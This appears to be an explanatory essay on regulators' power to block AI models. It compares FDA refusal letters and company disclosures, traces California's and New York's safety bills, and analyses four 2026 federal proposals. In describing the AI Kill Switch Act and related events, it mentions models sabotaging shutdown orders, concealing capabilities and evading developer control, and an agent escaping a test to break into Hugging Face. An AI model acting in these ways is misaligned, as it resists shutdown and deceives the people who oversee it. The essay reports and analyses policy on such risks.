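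### What drug companies say about a refusal

The best measurements of how companies present refusals come from medicine, and they show companies avoiding attention. Peter Lurie, Harinder Chahal and colleagues (2015), in *Comparison of Content of FDA Letters Not Approving Applications for New Drugs*, examined 61 refusal letters that the FDA sent between 2008 and 2013. The letters were confidential at the time, but the researchers could read them because they worked at the agency. They split the letters into 687 statements and looked for each one in the company's press release.

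| What the researchers looked for | Result |
|---|---|
| Letters for which the company issued no press release | 11 of 61 (18%) |
| Letters with a press release that matched none of the FDA's statements | 13 of 61 (21%) |
| All FDA statements that appeared in a press release | 93 of 687 (14%) |
| Requests for a new trial of safety or efficacy that the company disclosed | 19 of 32 (59%) |
| Letters reporting higher death rates among treated patients, where the company disclosed this | 1 of 7 |

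The 14% figure exaggerates the problem somewhat, because press releases are short and many of the omitted statements may have been minor, but this doesn't explain the omitted deaths. Companies were much more open about requests for new trials, perhaps because a trial means a long delay that investors would notice anyway. The study measured omissions, so it doesn't show that the companies lied or disputed the FDA's findings in bad faith.

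These companies could stay silent because the FDA did not publish its letters. In July 2025 the agency began to release them, which lets outsiders compare each company's account with the FDA's. AI cases so far have been partly public. Anthropic could not hide the suspension of a model with so many users, and it published its own detailed account, but the Commerce Department never published its order or the evidence behind it. Readers could therefore check Anthropic's claims about other models much more easily than its claims about what officials had told it.

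### Attacks on reviewers and their motives

Politicians as well as companies have criticized AI regulators. When Italy's data protection authority blocked ChatGPT in 2023, Deputy Prime Minister Matteo Salvini called the decision disproportionate. The authority replied that it did not intend to hold back AI and that developers had to respect the rules on personal data. Both statements were about how far the law should reach, so they could not settle whether ChatGPT had mishandled anyone's data.

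In January 2026, as British ministers considered blocking X over Grok's sexualised images, Elon Musk said they wanted "any excuse for censorship". Liz Kendall, the technology secretary, told Parliament that the issue was violence against women and girls, not free speech. Musk's company announced limits on the images two days after Ofcom opened its investigation. A company can evidently attack a regulator's motives and make a concession in the same week, so harsh language doesn't reliably show whether a threat has worked.

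Reviewers can face attacks from their own superiors too. In June 2025, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed the US AI Safety Institute as CAISI, saying that "censorship and regulations have been used under the guise of national security". A year later his department blocked Fable 5 on national security grounds, and its export control chief referred to CAISI when a House committee asked about the analysis. If officials discredit a reviewer and later rely on it, a developer can easily contest its findings by citing the officials' own criticism.

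Accusations about motives sometimes identify a real conflict of interest. In July 2024, opponents of a California AI safety bill pointed out that Dan Hendrycks, who led the Center for AI Safety and whose allies had sponsored the bill, had also co-founded Gray Swan, which sold AI safety tools. The bill could have brought the company customers. Hendrycks gave up his shares and challenged investors who opposed the bill to show that their own motives were pure. Giving up the shares removed the conflict but had no bearing on whether the bill was good.

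Officials have accused developers of hidden motives as well. Albergotti (2025), in *Anthropic emerges as an adversary to Trump's big bill*, reported that White House officials were annoyed by Anthropic's lobbying against a ban on state AI laws and by its hiring of former Biden administration staff, including Elizabeth Kelly, the first director of the AI Safety Institute. That October, the White House adviser David Sacks accused Anthropic of using fear to get regulations that would favour it. Amodei answered that the California law his company had supported exempted smaller developers. The exemption is relevant to the charge that Anthropic wanted to burden start-ups, but a large company can benefit from regulation in other ways.

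Such disputes make later decisions harder to interpret. A developer that has heard officials question its motives will suspect a political reason for any block, even a justified one. In disputes inside a company, such as the one over OpenAI and Microsoft's Deployment Safety Board, people also disagree about who told the truth, and outsiders have even less evidence to judge by. Publishing the evidence helps in both cases because other experts can then assess it without trusting either side.

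### Two state bans on unsafe releases

Developers can also try to prevent a blocking power from becoming law. Legislators in California and New York each passed a ban on releasing dangerous models, but neither took effect.

California's SB 1047, which State Senator Scott Wiener introduced in February 2024, applied to models that cost more than $100 million to train. It prohibited developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of "critical harm", such as mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage from certain attacks. The state's attorney general could enforce this in court, but developers did not need a regulator's approval before release. New York's RAISE Act, which the legislature passed in June 2025, had a similar prohibition for models that could contribute to at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage.

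| Version | Rule on release | Enforcement |
|---|---|---|
| SB 1047 before the August 2024 amendments | No release with an unreasonable risk of critical harm; developers must give "reasonable assurance" of safety | The attorney general could sue over poor safety practices before any disaster; a new state division would oversee developers |
| SB 1047 as passed | The prohibition remained, but the standard became "reasonable care" | The attorney general could ask a court to stop dangerous conduct, but had less power to seek penalties before harm; no new division |
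| RAISE Act as passed | No deployment with an unreasonable risk of critical harm | Fines of up to $10 million, then $30 million for later violations |
| RAISE Act after the governor's amendments | No prohibition; developers publish safety frameworks and report incidents | Fines of up to $1 million, then $3 million |

Anthropic asked for several of the amendments to SB 1047. In a July 2024 letter, it argued that the state should hold companies responsible for disasters instead of policing their safety practices in advance. After the bill was amended, Anthropic wrote that its benefits probably outweighed its drawbacks. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed the bill, while Musk supported it. OpenAI argued that Congress should set the rules and that the bill might drive companies out of California. Wiener replied that the bill covered anyone doing business in the state, so moving the head office would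 make no difference.

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in September 2024. He objected that it singled out the largest and most expensive models, whether or not people used them in risky settings, and could give the public a false sense of security. In 2025 he signed a successor, SB 53, which requires disclosure but gives nobody the power to block a model.

Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark said in June 2025 that New York's RAISE Act appeared too broad and could harm smaller companies. State Senator Andrew Gounardes, one of its sponsors, said the bill did not apply to small companies. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December after the legislature agreed to amendments that brought it close to SB 53. It takes effect on January 1, 2027. A political group funded by technology investors announced a campaign against the act's other sponsor, Alex Bores, who was running for Congress.

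Both states dropped the ban and kept the disclosure rules. Industry lobbying is a likely reason, but other explanations also fit the timing. The Spokesman-Review's *Trump moves to stop states from passing AI laws* describes how President Trump signed an order against state AI laws after Congress had twice declined to override them. Hochul signed the RAISE Act days later, and may have considered a law modelled on California's easier to defend.

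### The power to block in four federal proposals

In 2026, members of Congress and the AI developer Anthropic proposed federal powers to block AI models. The proposals differ most in who could block a model before a court has heard the developer.

| | AI Kill Switch Act | FRONTIER Act | Senate draft | Anthropic's draft |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who decides | Secretary of Homeland Security | Secretary of Commerce | The government; its exact power is under negotiation | A federal judge, at the Commerce Department's request |
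| On what evidence | A finding that a "covered incident" has occurred | A written finding of imminent catastrophic risk; a preliminary one is enough at first | A judgement that a model is unsafe | An imminent risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage |
| How fast | The developer acts as soon as practicable after an order | Immediately, for up to 45 days | Not settled | Evaluators report within 72 hours; the judge controls the timing after that |
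| Appeal | A request to the secretary | A hearing at the department, then federal court | Federal court | The decision starts in federal court |

### The AI Kill Switch Act

The AI Kill Switch Act would let officials act on the widest range of behaviour. Anadolu's *What is the US AI Kill Switch Act* lists possible triggers, including a model sabotaging a shutdown order, a model concealing what it can do, and unintended behaviour that causes 10 deaths or $100 million in damage. Orders would have to be proportionate, so officials might first disable one ability or reduce the model's computing power. Starting with these milder measures resembles the enforcement pyramid that Ayres and Braithwaite recommend, and for moderate problems they are a more credible threat than a full shutdown.

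But the act mainly gives officials power over products already on sale. According to Broadband Breakfast, it covers only systems that earned their operator at least $500 million in the previous year. A new model has no such earnings unless officials treat it as a version of an older one, so a developer could often launch it before the act applied.

The act also exempts incidents during structured testing. This would probably have excluded the break-in at Hugging Face, which began in an OpenAI test of an unreleased model and prompted the bill. The exemption is sensible because developers would have less reason to look for dangerous behaviour if finding it in a test could lead to a shutdown. A narrower exemption could apply to what happens within the test but not to an agent that escapes from it.

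In Reason's *'AI Kill Switch Act' Won't Stop Rogue AI* (2026), Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, said that companies might treat the legal requirements as a "false baseline of safety" and stop there. The Act requires developers to be able to shut a model down, and they could fully comply without making the model any less likely to misbehave. The Chinese pass mark and the FDA's checklist of deficiencies carry a similar risk.

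### The FRONTIER Act

The House FRONTIER Act has the most detailed procedure. In the bill's text, Congresswoman Lori Trahan's *The FRONTIER Act* (2026), an emergency order goes through these steps:

1. The Commerce Secretary makes a preliminary determination and issues a provisional order. The developer gets notice and a chance to fix the problem first, unless the danger is too urgent.
2. The developer has 10 days to ask for a hearing.
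3. The secretary has 30 days to hold the hearing and decide. The department must share the information it relied on and show that adequate evidence supports the order.
4. The secretary can then issue a final order with written reasons. It lasts 90 days, and a renewal requires a new finding.
5. The developer can challenge a final order in the federal district court in Washington, which can overturn it if it is arbitrary or unlawful.

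No court could review a provisional order until a final one replaced it, except on constitutional claims. A developer might therefore wait 45 days for a judge, while the entire Fable 5 suspension lasted 18 days. The threat would be very credible because the secretary could act immediately and violations would cost up to $10 million a day. A mistaken order would also cause damage before any independent review.

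Under the FRONTIER Act, a developer would learn how much it must change, which it cannot reliably learn from a veto threat alone. Each order would have to state the conditions for lifting it and describe any repair that would remove the danger. An order could also apply only to a version without specified safeguards, so a version with them could stay on the market.

Clear conditions could encourage narrow fixes, because the secretary must lift the order once the developer meets them. If the only condition were to block one reported jailbreak, a new classifier for that jailbreak would be enough. The secretary could not then issue another provisional order against similar use without materially different facts. Requiring the safeguards to resist new attacks by independent testers would give the developer more reason to redesign them. By default, an order also covers modified versions of the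 model and later models trained largely on its outputs, so the developer could not avoid it by switching to one of those.

"Catastrophic risk" in the bill means a foreseeable and material risk that a model contributes to at least 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage, in one incident. Congresswoman Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) adds that help with a weapon counts only if it is "not otherwise publicly available". Anthropic's argument that weaker models could do what Fable 5 did would therefore have been central to a hearing under the bill, but in June 2026 no procedure required officials to answer it.

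*Congress moves at tech pace* points out that the high threshold would let the government act only on large dangers, even though developers would also have to report some incidents that cause no harm, such as a loss of control. Licensed outside verifiers would recommend repairs to the biggest developers, which would have to say what they planned to do. This part of the bill would fine a developer for refusing access or failing to respond, but not for declining the repair. Fathom (2026), a non-profit that supports the bill, wants the government to have more ways to make companies fix such problems early. Without them, the threat of a block would do little to change a design until a catastrophe was near.

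The act would also be the only way for any federal official, including the president, to restrict a model because of imminent catastrophic risk. A developer could sue over an order that bypassed the act. But the June 2026 order cited the danger that foreign military intelligence might use Anthropic's models. A future secretary could cite the same danger, and a court would have to decide whether catastrophic risk was a substantial part of the real reason for the order.

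### The Senate draft and Anthropic's draft

The Senate proposal is harder to assess because the senators have published no text. Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, describes talks between John Thune, Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar over a bill that would require developers to design their products with the goal of preventing catastrophic risks. This duty could influence a model before anyone threatened to block it, while the emergency powers in the House bills mostly would not. The negotiators disagreed over who should run the safety tests. If developers controlled them, the government might have the power to block a model but lack the evidence it needs to use that power.

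Anthropic circulated its own draft bill in autumn 2026. Business Today's *Anthropic quietly pitches draft bill* reports that Commerce officials who found an imminent risk would have to ask a federal judge in Washington to suspend the model. The risk would also have to come from a cyberattack, a biological weapon or a model evading its developer's control. Evaluators registered with the department would assess the models, and developers could pay them as long as the payment did not depend on the result.

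Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's federal affairs team, defended the court's role as a guard against abuse, comparing it to how judges handle urgent workplace dangers. thezvi objected that AI can cause irreversible harm, so the government should take a model down first and argue later. Whether to block first depends on how much harm each mistake would do. If a day with a dangerous model on the market does 20 times as much harm as a day without a harmless one, blocking first is better whenever the chance of danger exceeds 1 in 21, or about 5%. The threshold would be higher for a model that is probably harmless and widely used in hospitals.

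Requiring a judge's approval also affects whether the developer redesigns a model. In the earlier example, an expensive repair was worth making only if the chance of a block exceeded 20%. If the judge would grant only half of the department's requests, the developer would make the repair only if it put the chance of a request above 40%. Flaws that clearly fall short of 50 deaths or $1 billion would carry almost no risk of a block, so the threat would give the developer little reason to repair them. However, a block that a judge has approved is harder to dismiss as political, and officials may be more willing to seek one.

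Developers would choose the evaluators who supply most of the evidence. thezvi argued that these evaluators might be the government's only source inside a company. Cimino said Anthropic was considering how to prevent developers from shopping for a lenient evaluator. The draft does let a judge halt a company's internal use of a model, which both men considered an improvement.

The draft's effect on the government's other powers is less clear. The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?* says the draft bars every other department from suspending a model, while Cimino said it would not replace export controls or other national security powers. Both can be true only if the bar covers only certain grounds for suspension, as in the FRONTIER Act. Otherwise, had the draft been law, the government could not have issued the June order against Anthropic without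 a judge.

Anthropic has an obvious interest in such a rule, but it has also moved towards more regulation, from opposing enforcement before harm in 2024 to now supporting a power to block models in advance. Growing concern about its own technology could explain this, as could a change in the alternative to a new law. In 2024 that alternative was no blocking power, but since June 2026 it has been another sudden letter from the Commerce Department. Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic proposes federal AI safety law to Congress* quotes Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law and AI, who called the draft "pretty reasonable" and more than other frontier developers had done, but weaker than the FRONTIER Act.

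In its October letter to California's governor, Anthropic proposed giving the Commerce Department's role to the state's attorney general. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Anthropic tells Governor Gavin Newsom courts should be able to block* that OpenAI, in a letter to the governor, supported shutdown controls and auditors inside companies, but not court orders to block risky models.

### The bills at the end of 2026

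Congress had passed none of the four proposals by late November. The AI Kill Switch Act was still in the House Homeland Security Committee. Its Democratic sponsor, Ted Lieu, wants a vote before this Congress ends on January 3, and he will join the leadership of a new Democratic majority that month. The FRONTIER Act's Republican sponsor, Jay Obernolte, had hoped for a hearing in November and perhaps a vote in December (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). CNA reported that the Senate talks had produced no bill by the end of October.

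Disagreement over state law, more than the power to block, has been the main obstacle to federal legislation. The FRONTIER Act and Anthropic's draft would both override state rules on disclosure, outside audits and incident reports. Anthropic said in June that states should keep full authority unless Congress passed a strong federal law, and critics doubt that its draft is strong enough. On November 19, the FRONTIER Act's Democratic sponsor, Lori Trahan, outlined a version that would keep stricter state laws, but a week later she had not published the text. Lieu has said he would reject a bill that stops states from going further.

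Companies have also spent money to influence who writes these laws. thezvi cites a report that Meta took back $25 million of the $65 million it had put into the midterm elections, where it had backed opponents of AI regulation. Any bill not passed by January 3 will lapse, and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it in the new Congress. Until one passes, federal officials will have to rely on older powers, such as export controls, to stop a model whose developer objects.
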